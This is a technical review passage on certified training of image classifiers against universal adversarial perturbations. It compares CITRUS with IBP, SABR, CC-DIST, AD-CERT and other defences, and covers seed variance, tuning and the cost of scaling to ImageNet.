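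Certified training tightens the bounds by reducing the number of undecided ReLUs. Scaling down a first-layer neuron's weights achieves little by itself, because the pre-activation z shrinks along with its perturbation radius r, so the network has to change what its neurons respond to. For example, a neuron can detect an edge by computing ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for two neighbouring pixels. A perturbation can change the difference between the pixels by 2ε, so the ReLU is decided only if they differ by more than 4 grey levels at ε = 2/255, or 16 at 8/255. The same thresholds apply to a neuron that compares the average brightness of two large patches. Training can avoid the undecided range by removing the neuron or shifting its offset until it is always on or always off, but then the ReLU no longer distinguishes a faint edge from no edge. Clean accuracy falls because some images can be recognised only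 from such faint differences.

Small boxes weaken this pressure, but much less when ε is large. In a box of radius τ, the edge neuron needs a difference of 2τ around the box's centre. With the published ratios, that difference is 0.4 grey levels at ε = 2/255 and 11.2 at 8/255, compared with 4 and 16 for full IBP. SABR's lead over IBP in clean accuracy shrinks accordingly, from 12.4 points at 2/255 to 3.4 at 8/255.

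CITRUS's lead over SABR in clean accuracy grows instead, from 4.2 points at 2/255 to 10.7 at 8/255. CITRUS preserves clean accuracy mainly by leaving out the box around each image's own attack. Leaving it out probably preserves little accuracy at 2/255, where the box is tiny, and more at 8/255, where it is much wider. If this explanation is right, the lead could keep growing above 8/255, but the certified figures give no reason to expect the same for certification.

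Linear bounds keep δ as a variable and can account for all the images sharing it, so training on them instead of intervals would seem natural.

### Why tighter bounds haven't solved the problem

For per-input perturbations, training on tighter bounds usually works worse than IBP. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations, or ways of enclosing an undecided ReLU, in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. They then trained networks with each relaxation and verified them with the same one. The accuracies below are for per-input perturbations on small convolutional networks.

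| Relaxation | Treatment of undecided ReLUs | Tightness | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | interval | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | interval, but decided ReLUs stay exact | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | IBP for inner layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | two parallel lines | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | upper line as in DeepZ, lower line chosen case by case | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

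IBP, the loosest relaxation, gives the best network in both columns. This is paradoxical because a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every image that IBP certifies on any network, including the best one that IBP training could find. With a perfect optimiser, training on the tighter relaxation would therefore do at least as well. The worse results must come from optimising the tighter loss with gradient descent.

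Jovanović and colleagues identify two obstacles. The first is discontinuity. Consider a network with a single ReLU and output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. When w is at most 0, CROWN uses zero as the ReLU's lower line and finds the correct minimum. When w rises just above 0, CROWN switches to the line x + w, and its bound drops from 1 to almost 0. The gradient just below w = 0 is zero, so gradient descent cannot anticipate the drop. In a large network, each undecided ReLU can cause such jumps. IBP and DeepZ do not have them.

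DeepZ faces the second obstacle, sensitivity. The slope of its lines is u/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper limits on the ReLU's input. Both limits depend on the weights, so the multiplications and divisions compound from layer to layer. When the first layer's weights shift along a fixed direction, the IBP bound changes as a piecewise linear function, while the DeepZ bound changes as a ratio of polynomials. In a network with three weight layers of 100 neurons, the degree of these polynomials can reach 60,000 in the worst case. A loss of this kind can have many local optima in which training gets stuck. CROWN faces both obstacles.

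The best evidence that discontinuity is harmful comes from a controlled test on MNIST. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU by a constant. They compared this with strictly tighter versions, which widened the intervals by a smaller amount that jumped as the weights changed. Certified accuracy rose from 80.0% to 81.8% with few jumps, but fell to 57.0% with very frequent jumps, although the spread between runs was large. Attempts to repair the tighter relaxations mostly replaced one defect with another. For example, removing CROWN's jumps made it much looser. None of the repaired versions outperformed IBP.

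*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) partly overcomes the paradox, which is an obstacle to optimisation. It averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and narrow local optima. One variant doesn't need gradients of the relaxation, while a second uses them and is much more efficient. The paper reports that training with tight relaxations in this way beats state-of-the-art methods on the same architecture in many but not all settings.

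Both papers study per-input perturbations, but the problem also affects CITRUS. Xu and Singh chose IBP because it is fast and its optimisation is well behaved. Replacing it with linear bounds in a shared δ would let the training loss represent the shared perturbation directly, but those bounds use the same lines to bound undecided ReLUs. Smoothing would be an obvious thing to try.

### Do the data impose a ceiling?

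Some of the decline with ε might be unavoidable. If two images of different classes are close enough together, no classifier can be robust on both against per-input perturbations. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) tried to calculate the resulting limit from the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier can achieve when the same image could belong to more than one class. Requiring robustness spreads each image's label over its whole box, which is like adding a random perturbation from the box to every image. Zhang and Sun prove that this never lowers the Bayes error. They then count as errors all images whose boxes reach the boundary of the best classifier for the spread-out data.

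For CIFAR-10, this gives a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy at ε = 2/255. The ceiling falls as ε grows, so it would be lower at 8/255. CITRUS's certified universal accuracy at 2/255 is 66.98%, but there is more room for improvement than this 0.51-point gap suggests, for several reasons.

One objection to Zhang and Sun's calculation is that it needs the probability distribution of CIFAR-10 images, which they estimate from samples. Such estimates are unreliable in 3,072 dimensions. Another is that the classes in real datasets may be well separated, so that boxes of this size don't overlap. Zhang and Sun answer that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. But disagreement about a blurry image doesn't show that an image with a different label lies within 2 grey levels of it.

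The formula also doesn't give an upper limit for all classifiers. On Chan, a synthetic two-class dataset, Zhang and Sun's trained network reaches 32.35% certified accuracy, and they put the ceiling at most 7.1 points higher. But a classifier that always predicts the more common class exceeds that ceiling, because it is right on at least half of the data and no perturbation can change its answer. The formula fixes the decision boundary of one particular classifier, while another may have a boundary near fewer data points or have no boundary. The 67.49% is therefore an estimate under strong assumptions, and a better network could exceed it.

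Even a correct per-input ceiling wouldn't apply to shared perturbations. A per-input attacker can push any image near the boundary across it, but a single δ that pushes one image across may push images on the other side further from the boundary. A weaker limit does hold, although Zhang and Sun don't derive it. Accuracy under the worst δ is at most the average accuracy over all δ in the box, which is the classifier's accuracy on the spread-out data and can't exceed 1 minus the Bayes error of those data. For Chan at ε = 0.15, this Bayes error is 9.66%, so the limit for a shared perturbation is about 90%. For Moons, another synthetic dataset, the limit is about 91%, compared with Zhang and Sun's per-input ceiling of 85.72%. They give no Bayes error for the spread-out CIFAR-10 data, so the limit for CIFAR-10 can't be calculated from their results.

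Measurements suggest that any ceiling on accuracy under shared perturbations of size 8/255 is far above what CITRUS certifies. Shafahi and colleagues' universal adversarial training kept 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a universal attack of that size. A stronger attack might lower this figure, but if it is roughly right, accuracy more than twice the 39.88% that CITRUS certifies is possible on this dataset, and most of the shortfall comes from the bounds and the training.

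## How does it compare with cheaper defences and newer certified training?

Defences that need less compute produce far more accurate networks than CITRUS does, whether or not a known universal attack is applied, but a verifier can prove almost nothing about those networks' robustness. Newer certified training for per-input perturbations now outperforms CITRUS on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, CITRUS still has higher clean accuracy than these methods, but its lead in certified universal accuracy at ε = 2/255 is too small to trust.

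### Universal adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues' universal adversarial training keeps a single perturbation for the whole training set. It alternates between changing the network's weights to lower the loss on perturbed images and changing the perturbation to raise that loss. Sharing one perturbation avoids the new multi-step attack that ordinary adversarial training has to run on every image in every batch.

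In 2021, Benz and colleagues observed that universal perturbations don't harm all classes equally, so they trained with a separate perturbation for each class. An attacker who can choose one perturbation per class is at least as strong as a universal attacker, who must use the same one for every class, and at most as strong as a per-input attacker.

Xu and Singh compared both methods with CITRUS on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

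| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified universal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, per-input | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Universal adversarial, class-wise | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |

(The introduction to their paper gives 35.62% as CITRUS's certified figure, but that is its clean accuracy on TinyImageNet.)

The 1.51% is low because the proof failed, not because an attack succeeded. Shafahi and colleagues measured about 92% accuracy under a universal attack on networks trained with their method, so the true worst-case accuracy of such a network lies between about 1% and 92%. For CITRUS the range is much narrower, from 39.88% to its clean accuracy of 63.12%.

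Even the top of CITRUS's range is almost 30 points below the accuracy of universal adversarial training under attack. A new attack would have to lower the adversarially trained network's accuracy by more than 50 points to bring it below CITRUS's guaranteed accuracy. CITRUS is therefore the better choice only for someone who needs a proof or expects attacks much stronger than the known ones.

The networks in this comparison may also differ in architecture. The 87.25% exactly matches the clean accuracy that Shafahi and colleagues reported for per-input adversarial training, so it may come from a different network than the seven-layer one used for CITRUS, and larger networks are usually harder to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It trained one network with per-input adversarial training and another, with the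 same seven-layer architecture, using CC-DIST, a certified training method described below. AutoAttack, in the fourth column, is a standard set of strong per-input attacks.

| Dataset, ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Per-input certified accuracy, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | CC-DIST | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
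| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | CC-DIST | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | CC-DIST | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

Adversarial training gives almost no certificates on CIFAR-10, even with the same architecture and a much more thorough verifier, so the failure comes mostly from the training. The problem is less severe for very small perturbations. At 1/255, the verifier could prove robustness for a sixth of the images.

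The 8/255 rows also allow a rough comparison with CITRUS. A universal attacker is weaker than a per-input one, so if AutoAttack missed few of the attackable images, the adversarially trained network keeps about 41% accuracy under any universal perturbation, and probably more. That is close to the 39.88% that CITRUS guarantees, and the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy is 15 points higher. Ordinary adversarial training may already provide the robustness that CITRUS certifies, but current verifiers cannot prove it.

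### Democratic Training

Both kinds of adversarial training need the training data and full control of the training process. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) proposes a method for repairing networks that someone else has already trained. The method needs at most 5% of the training images and doesn't change the architecture.

The method relies on an observation about hidden layers. Sun and colleagues apply a softmax to a layer's activations, which turns them into positive numbers p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1, and compute the entropy

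H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy (H) is high when many neurons share the activation and low when a few account for most of it. In a layer of four neurons, H is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if all are equally active, but only 0.17 if one has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each. In the first layers, images with and without a universal perturbation had similar entropy. In the deep layers, the perturbed images had clearly lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation alone. Sun and colleagues conclude that the perturbation contains a few strong features that dominate those of the image, which agrees with the theory that a universal perturbation acts like an object of its own.

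The repair doesn't compute any universal perturbations. For each clean image, it takes gradient steps that lower the entropy of a deep layer and keeps the change within the size limit. It then trains the network to classify both the clean image and the low-entropy version correctly, with the loss

α · (loss on the low-entropy image) + (1 − α) · (loss on the clean image)

where α sets the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. The network has to learn to rely on many features instead of the few that dominate the low-entropy version, which is where the name comes from.

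Sun and colleagues repaired seven networks and attacked each with universal perturbations aimed at eight randomly chosen target classes. The success rate is the share of images from other classes that the network assigned to the target class.

| Network | Clean accuracy before repair | Change in clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, before → after | Attack success, before → after | Repair time |
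|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93% | −3 points | 15.4% → 86.0% | 93.3% → 3.1% | 21 min |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 73% | −2 points | 13.4% → 61.7% | 71.4% → 0.2% | 8 min |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 70% | −4 points | 6.7% → 43.1% | 70.1% → 7.7% | 36 min |
| Average of all seven | 83% | −2 points | 12.6% → 69.3% | 79.4% → 2.8% | 19 min |

For comparison, Xu and Singh needed 1,185 minutes to train CITRUS on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they used an older graphics card and did not start from a trained network.

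Four other ways of computing the perturbation gave similar results on six of the networks, with average accuracy after repair between 66.2% and 73.4%. One of the four uses a visible patch that covers 2% of the image instead of a faint pattern. Two rival defences kept more accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, reached 81.6% under attack and lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. DensePure, which removes noise from several copies of the image and takes a vote, reached 80.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points.

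These results are weaker evidence than they look. The description of the main experiments suggests that the repaired networks were tested on perturbations computed for the original ones. This matters because newly computed perturbations still worked against the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained. An attacker who knows about the repair could look for perturbations that cause errors without lowering the entropy, and the main experiments don't include such an attack. All of the tested perturbations aim at a particular class, whereas a universal attacker, as CITRUS defines it, only needs to cause wrong answers. The results tables also leave out ε, so the 86.0% can't be compared directly with results at ε = 8/255.

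None of this shows that the repair fails, but an untested attack might break it, and no verifier has ruled that out. The low-entropy images are a kind of adversarial example, so certification would probably give loose bounds here, as it does for adversarially trained networks.

### Certified training after CITRUS

The strongest recent methods for per-input certified training combine an attack with interval bounds. TAPS, one of the methods that Xu and Singh compared with CITRUS, splits the network in two. IBP pushes the box of allowed images through the first part to get a box of possible intermediate values. A PGD attack then searches that box for the values on which the rest of the network does worst. The attack tends to underestimate the loss, which offsets part of IBP's overestimate.

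CC-IBP mixes the two at the output instead. For each wrong class it computes the margin m under a PGD attack and the lower limit l that IBP gives for the same margin, and trains on

(1 − α)m + αl

This is adversarial training at α = 0 and IBP training at α = 1. If the margin is 0.6 under attack and the IBP bound is −2.4, training with α = 0.1 uses a margin of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−2.4) = 0.30. MTL-IBP combines the two losses in the same way, instead of the margins. Xu and Singh did not compare CITRUS with either method.

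CC-DIST adds a teacher, which is a network of the same architecture with ordinary adversarial training. De Palma reasons that the teacher has learned a better representation of images than certified training can find by itself, even though its own robustness can't be proved. Let t be the value of one of the teacher's features, meaning one of the activations just before its last layer, on the clean image. For the student, a mixture like the one in CC-IBP gives an interval from a to b for the same feature. CC-DIST adds the penalty

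max{(a − t)², (b − t)²}

for every feature. With t = 2.0 and an interval from 1.5 to 3.0, the penalty is 1.0. Lowering it moves the interval towards the teacher's value and also makes it narrower, which helps the verifier.

AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keeps the teacher away from the bounds. Its loss is

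(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on attacked x) + α · L_IBP

where KL measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The student sees an attacked image and has to reproduce the answer that the teacher gives on the clean one. This replaces the usual label with a milder goal. Cross-entropy with a single correct label keeps falling as the margin grows, so training never stops pushing. If the teacher gives the correct class 80% and a wrong class 10%, the student's best margin between them is ln 8 ≈ 2.1, and nothing is gained by going further. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

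This works only if the student is trained on attacked images. When Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and trained a student at 8/255 to copy the teacher only on clean images, the student reached 81.32% accuracy on clean images but 0.52% under AutoAttack, compared with the teacher's 42.48% under AutoAttack.

The next table compares both methods with CITRUS. The certified columns measure different things because one lets the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each image, while the other requires the same perturbation for all five images in a group.

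| Dataset, ε | Method | Clean accuracy | Per-input certified accuracy | Certified universal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% | – |
| | CITRUS | 99.27% | – | 98.41% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% | – |
| | CITRUS | 99.04% | – | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.59% | 64.43% | – |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | – |
| | CITRUS | 83.45% | – | 66.98% |
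| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-DIST | 55.18% | 35.05% | – |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | – |
| | CITRUS | 63.12% | – | 39.88% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-DIST | 43.86% | 27.61% | – |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% | – |
| | CITRUS | 35.62% | – | 26.27% |

The main evaluations of CC-DIST and AD-CERT measure certified accuracy only per input, but each per-input figure is also a lower bound on certified universal accuracy. On TinyImageNet, these bounds show that both newer methods certify more than CITRUS against universal perturbations, although neither was trained for them. Their clean accuracy is also 4 to 8 points higher. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz network SortNet has 40.39% per-input certified accuracy, which exceeds CITRUS's certified universal accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 8 points lower.

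On CIFAR-10, the per-input figures for CC-DIST and AD-CERT are below CITRUS's universal ones, so the comparison depends on how much higher their universal figures would be. For the IBP and SABR networks, the universal figures were higher than the published per-input figures by 2.5 to 6.6 points at 2/255 and by 3.8 to 6.4 points at 8/255. With similar increases, CC-DIST and AD-CERT would have certified universal accuracy of about 67% to 72% at 2/255 and 39% to 42% at 8/255, compared with 66.98% and 39.88% for CITRUS. This estimate is rough because the universal and per-input figures come from different verifiers, but it suggests that CITRUS no longer has the highest certified universal accuracy at either perturbation size.

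CITRUS still has higher clean accuracy than CC-DIST on CIFAR-10, by 1.9 points at 2/255 and 7.9 points at 8/255. The newer ideas could also be added to CITRUS. De Palma tested a version of CC-DIST for SABR that computes the feature penalty over SABR's small box. This raised clean accuracy on TinyImageNet from 41.13% to 43.92%. CITRUS uses the same kind of box but centres it on another image's attack, so the penalty would need little change to work with CITRUS.

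### Differences between training runs

Xu and Singh report one figure per setting, without error bars. Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so a second run would give slightly different figures. CITRUS's certified universal accuracy is higher than that of the best rival in each setting by 0.24 points on MNIST at 0.3, 0.36 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1.56 points on TinyImageNet. It is lower by 0.24 points on MNIST at 0.1 and 1.69 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

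Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, argue that certified robustness can vary enormously with the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in a training run. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed, stopped each run once accuracy reached 99.4%, and tried to certify 100 test images per network with α,β-CROWN. At ε = 0.007, the average per-input certified accuracy was 54.3%, with a standard deviation between seeds of 28.9 points, compared with only 0.057 points for clean accuracy. For networks trained to detect frost in images of the Martian surface, the standard deviation of certified accuracy reached 11.8 points.

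Le and Cao also list 11 papers on certified robustness, including the one that introduced SABR, that claim improvements of 2 to 10 points without giving confidence intervals. They call such results unconvincing because the improvements are all smaller than the standard deviations they measured themselves.

That conclusion goes too far for certified training. The ten networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to make them certifiable, and they were tested at values of ε where their certified accuracy was falling steeply. The average fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference in robustness of about 0.001, a quarter of one grey level. Certified accuracy falls much more slowly for networks with certified training on MNIST. CITRUS loses only 2.8 points when ε rises from 0.1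 to 0.3, so a shift of a quarter of a grey level would hardly matter.

Direct measurements for certified training give far smaller values. De Palma trained each CC-DIST and CC-IBP network six times and most others four times. The reported 95% confidence intervals for average per-input certified accuracy range from ±0.13 to ±0.85 points. This implies a standard deviation between runs of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 points, depending on the method, the dataset and how De Palma computed the intervals.

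Suppose the results of CITRUS and its rivals each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.7 points, so 95% of differences due to chance would be within 1.4 points. The leads of 0.24 and 0.36 points are well inside this range. The lead on TinyImageNet and the deficit at 8/255 are just outside it, so they are probably real, though a standard deviation of 0.9 would put both in doubt. CITRUS might also vary more than the other methods because it trains on batches of only five images. Its leads in clean accuracy of 3.7 points at 2/255 and 10.3 points at 8/255 are far too large to be due to chance.

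Testing on a small share of the images can distort results much more than the choice of random seed does. On ImageNet scaled down to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma reports an average per-input certified accuracy of 14.12% for CC-DIST on the whole test set, but one of those networks reached only 5.6% on the first 500 images. Xu and Singh avoided this by certifying the full test sets.

### Differences in tuning

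A rival method can also look weak because nobody tuned it well. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) examines this for several per-input methods. Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the box radius in SABR or α in MTL-IBP. Most papers publish one combination of settings, often chosen by hand, so a comparison depends on which trade-off each paper's settings give.

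Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where raising either accuracy would lower the other. They gave every method the same search budget and used an automatic optimiser to choose all the settings together, including the learning rate, the length of the training phases and the ε used in training. Complete verification takes too long to repeat for every candidate, so they used a faster, incomplete verifier to guide the search.

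For most methods, the search found settings that beat the published results on both clean and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that recent progress is much smaller than papers have claimed, especially at larger ε. No method was best everywhere, but SABR tended to do best where clean accuracy was high and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.

CITRUS's apparent lead over SABR on TinyImageNet came from Xu and Singh comparing it with a weak version of SABR. The SABR network they used had 28.85% clean accuracy and 21.53% certified universal accuracy. The benchmark CTBench, which tuned each method by trying up to 250 combinations of settings, lists SABR at 30.58% clean and 20.96% per-input certified accuracy. When De Palma trained SABR, also on a seven-layer network, it averaged 41.13% clean and 26.46% per-input certified accuracy. That matches CITRUS's 26.27% certified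 universal accuracy, even though per-input certification is a stricter test, and the clean accuracy is 5.5 points higher than CITRUS's. CITRUS might also improve with better tuning, since Xu and Singh took its box ratio from the SABR paper and most of its other training choices from earlier work.

De Palma's runs closely reproduced the published SABR results on CIFAR-10. They gave 79.38% clean accuracy at 2/255 and 52.34% at 8/255, almost the same as the figures Xu and Singh used.

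Results can also get worse when a different group reruns a method. Melis and colleagues reran CC-DIST in CTBench with the same teacher and verifier as AD-CERT. At 2/255, its per-input certified accuracy was 59.80% on CIFAR-10 and 23.57% on TinyImageNet, compared with 64.60% and 27.88% in the original work. They kept the most important original settings and acknowledge that further tuning of CC-DIST and its teacher could narrow the gap. These differences of four to five points are several times larger than the differences between seeds. With the lower TinyImageNet figure, CC-DIST's per-input result would no longer be high enough to prove that it beats CITRUS, but AD-CERT's still would be.

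The most important comparison for CITRUS at 8/255, with SABR trained at a smaller ε, is missing. At 8/255, CITRUS has ten points more clean accuracy than SABR and 1.7 points less certified universal accuracy. Per-input training might achieve the same trade-off simply by using a smaller ε. CITRUS's boxes at this size already cover every perturbation up to 3.2/255 for every image, so the natural test is to train SABR at several values of ε between 3.2/255 and 8/255 and verify all the networks against universal perturbations of 8/255. If one of these SABR networks reached 63% clean and 40% certified universal accuracy, CITRUS would have gained nothing by attacking the other images in the batch.

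Suresh and colleagues' tests of RABBit provide some further evidence on whether CITRUS's results carry over to other networks. On smaller networks, CITRUS and SABR training nearly tied on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while CITRUS led by 11 points on MNIST at 0.15. Each result comes from a single network, and the tests aren't an independent replication because Singh co-wrote both papers.

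## What would larger datasets cost?

Training CITRUS on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels would take about a month on the graphics card that Xu and Singh used, and more than a year at the usual 224 × 224. Several dozen cards could cut either to days. Accuracy is a harder limit than computing time, and it falls as the number of classes grows. CITRUS classifies only 35.62% of clean images correctly on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000.

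### How the work grows with the batch

In a batch of B images, CITRUS bounds each image's loss on boxes around the attacks on the other B − 1 images, so it propagates B(B − 1) boxes. An epoch, one pass through all N training images, has N/B batches and therefore N(B − 1) boxes. The count is quadratic in B per batch but linear in B per epoch, which explains why Xu and Singh call the running time quadratic in the batch size in one place and roughly linear in another. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, batches of five give 200,000 boxes per epoch and batches of ten give 450,000.

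The attacks add computation that doesn't depend on B. If one forward and one backward pass through the network count as one unit of work, a 20-step PGD attack takes 20 units per image. Propagating a box with IBP takes about two units, so the four boxes used with batches of five take about eight. CITRUS needs about 28 units per image in total, compared with ten for SABR, which uses an eight-step attack and one box. Moving to batches of ten would raise the 28 units to 38, an increase of only 36%.

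### Measured times

Xu and Singh ran all their experiments on a desktop computer with one GeForce RTX 3090 graphics card. For each dataset, they report one time for certifying a network on the whole test set.

| Dataset | ε | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 527 min | 8 h |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 492 min | 8 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 1,004 min | 11 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1,185 min | 11 h |
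| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 3,583 min | 18 h |

The CITRUS paper reports that SABR takes about 238 minutes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and that CITRUS takes 4.21 times as long. That would be 1,002 minutes, which fits the CITRUS run at 2/255 instead. The published times for 8/255 give a factor of about 5.

Either factor is well above the 2.8 expected from the number of passes. Small batches probably explain much of the difference, because five images leave most of a graphics card idle. With batches of five, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 10,000 weight updates, compared with 391 for SABR's usual batches of 128. If small batches are the cause, CITRUS could run faster on the same card by processing many groups of five in parallel.

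### From TinyImageNet to ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, about 12.8 times as many as TinyImageNet. If the image size, the network and the number of epochs stay the same, training time should grow by the same factor, from 3,583 minutes (about 2.5 days) to about 32 days. A 224 × 224 image has 12.25 times as many pixels as a 64 × 64 image. If time also grows in proportion to pixels, training would take about 390 days.

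We can check the first step against De Palma's running times for CC-DIST, which was trained on both TinyImageNet and ImageNet at 64 × 64. The ImageNet run had half as many epochs, so by the rule it should have taken 6.4 times as long. It took 5.9 times as long (3.7 days compared with 15 hours). If half the epochs were also enough for CITRUS, training would take 16 days instead of 32.

The extrapolation to 224 × 224 images is less certain. From De Palma's CIFAR-10 runs at 8/255 to the TinyImageNet runs, the number of pixels quadruples, but the time per image in each epoch grows only 2.7 times. Small images may leave part of the GPU idle, in which case 390 days is too high. But the first fully connected layer of the same seven-layer network grows from about 67 million weights for 64 × 64 images to 822 million for 224 × 224. A network suited to full ImageNet would probably also need more layers,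 which the estimate leaves out.

Training on ImageNet is still feasible. If the work divided evenly, 64 cards would finish the 390-day run in about six days. A batch of five images is too small to occupy 64 cards, but each card could process its own groups of five, and the optimiser could average the gradients over all of them. The theorem behind CITRUS allows this because it only requires a group of images that exchange attacks, and this group can be smaller than the batch for a weight update. There would be fewer and less noisy updates, so the learning rate and schedule would need new tuning.

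Tuning may take more computing time than the final run. Kaulen and colleagues count up to 250 runs in CTBench's search. On one card, that many runs would take 22 years at 32 days each, or more than 260 years at 390 days each. Researchers can avoid most of this by choosing settings on smaller datasets. De Palma, for example, found a good weight for the distillation penalty in early CIFAR-10 experiments and kept it for ImageNet.

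### Verification and the number of classes

Training time hardly depends on the number of classes, which affects only the last layer. Verification depends on it more, because the mixed-integer program of Zeng and colleagues has one variable qᵢ for each image and one variable sᵢⱼ for each wrong class of each image. For n images and K classes, this makes n + n(K − 1) = nK binary variables. The number of ordering constraints, which compare every pair of wrong classes, grows with the square of K.

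| Dataset | Classes | 0–1 variables for five images | Ordering constraints for five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | 360 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 1,000 | 197,010 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,985,010 |

A limit of 1,000 variables would thus allow 100 images with 10 classes, five images with 200 classes, or one image with 1,000 classes. Smaller groups of images are a serious drawback because larger groups give a tighter bound on the damage from a universal perturbation.

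The quadratic growth is avoidable. The program only has to know whether some wrong class has a bound of zero or less, and it doesn't matter which class has the lowest. Two simpler constraints can replace the original three:

aᵢⱼ · δ + bᵢⱼ ≤ τ(1 − sᵢⱼ) for each image i and wrong class j

Σⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 1 − qᵢ for each image i

The first constraint lets sᵢⱼ equal 1 only if the bound for class j is at most zero. The second lets qᵢ equal 0 only if at least one class meets this condition. Minimising the average of the qᵢ gives the same answer as before, with 5,000 constraints for five ImageNet images instead of about five million.

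The verifier can also use fewer variables. If the margin against a wrong class stays positive over the whole box, no allowed perturbation can make the network choose that class, so the verifier can leave it out. De Palma's per-input verifier does this on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, dropping every class that a quick bound rules out. If ten wrong classes remained for each image, five ImageNet images would need only 55 variables.

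The measured times also suggest that the number of variables isn't yet the bottleneck. Each test set has 2,000 groups of five images, so verification takes about 20 seconds per group on CIFAR-10 and 32 seconds on TinyImageNet, even though the full program for TinyImageNet has 20 times as many variables. One likely reason is that RACoon builds the program only after removing the images that a per-input verifier can certify.

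ImageNet's 50,000 validation images make 10,000 groups of five. At 32 seconds per group, verification would take less than four days. If the larger number of classes made each group take five times as long, it would take about 19 days. The groups are independent, so they can be verified in parallel on any number of machines.

More thorough verifiers take longer. De Palma's branch-and-bound verifier spends up to ten minutes on each image. Using it to verify CC-DIST on ImageNet at 64 × 64 would take an estimated 14 days, almost four times as long as training the student network. Lipschitz networks, whose outputs cannot change faster than a known rate, avoid this long verification step because a single forward pass gives both the prediction and its certificate (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

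### Accuracy on downscaled ImageNet

Researchers have already applied per-input certified training to ImageNet at 64 × 64. The table gives results at ε = 1/255, which De Palma collected from earlier papers and from the first of several new runs of CC-IBP and CC-DIST.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Per-input certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 15.96% | 6.13% |
| CROWN-IBP | 16.23% | 8.73% |
| SortNet | 14.79% | 9.54% |
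| SABR | 20.33% | 12.39% |
| CC-IBP | 25.94% | 13.69% |
| CC-DIST | 28.17% | 13.96% |

Certified accuracy has more than doubled since IBP and is far above the 0.1% that random guessing would give. But even the best network misclassifies more than 70% of clean images. CC-DIST's clean accuracy averaged 28.62% over six runs, so no verifier could certify more than about 29% accuracy for such a network under a universal perturbation of this size.

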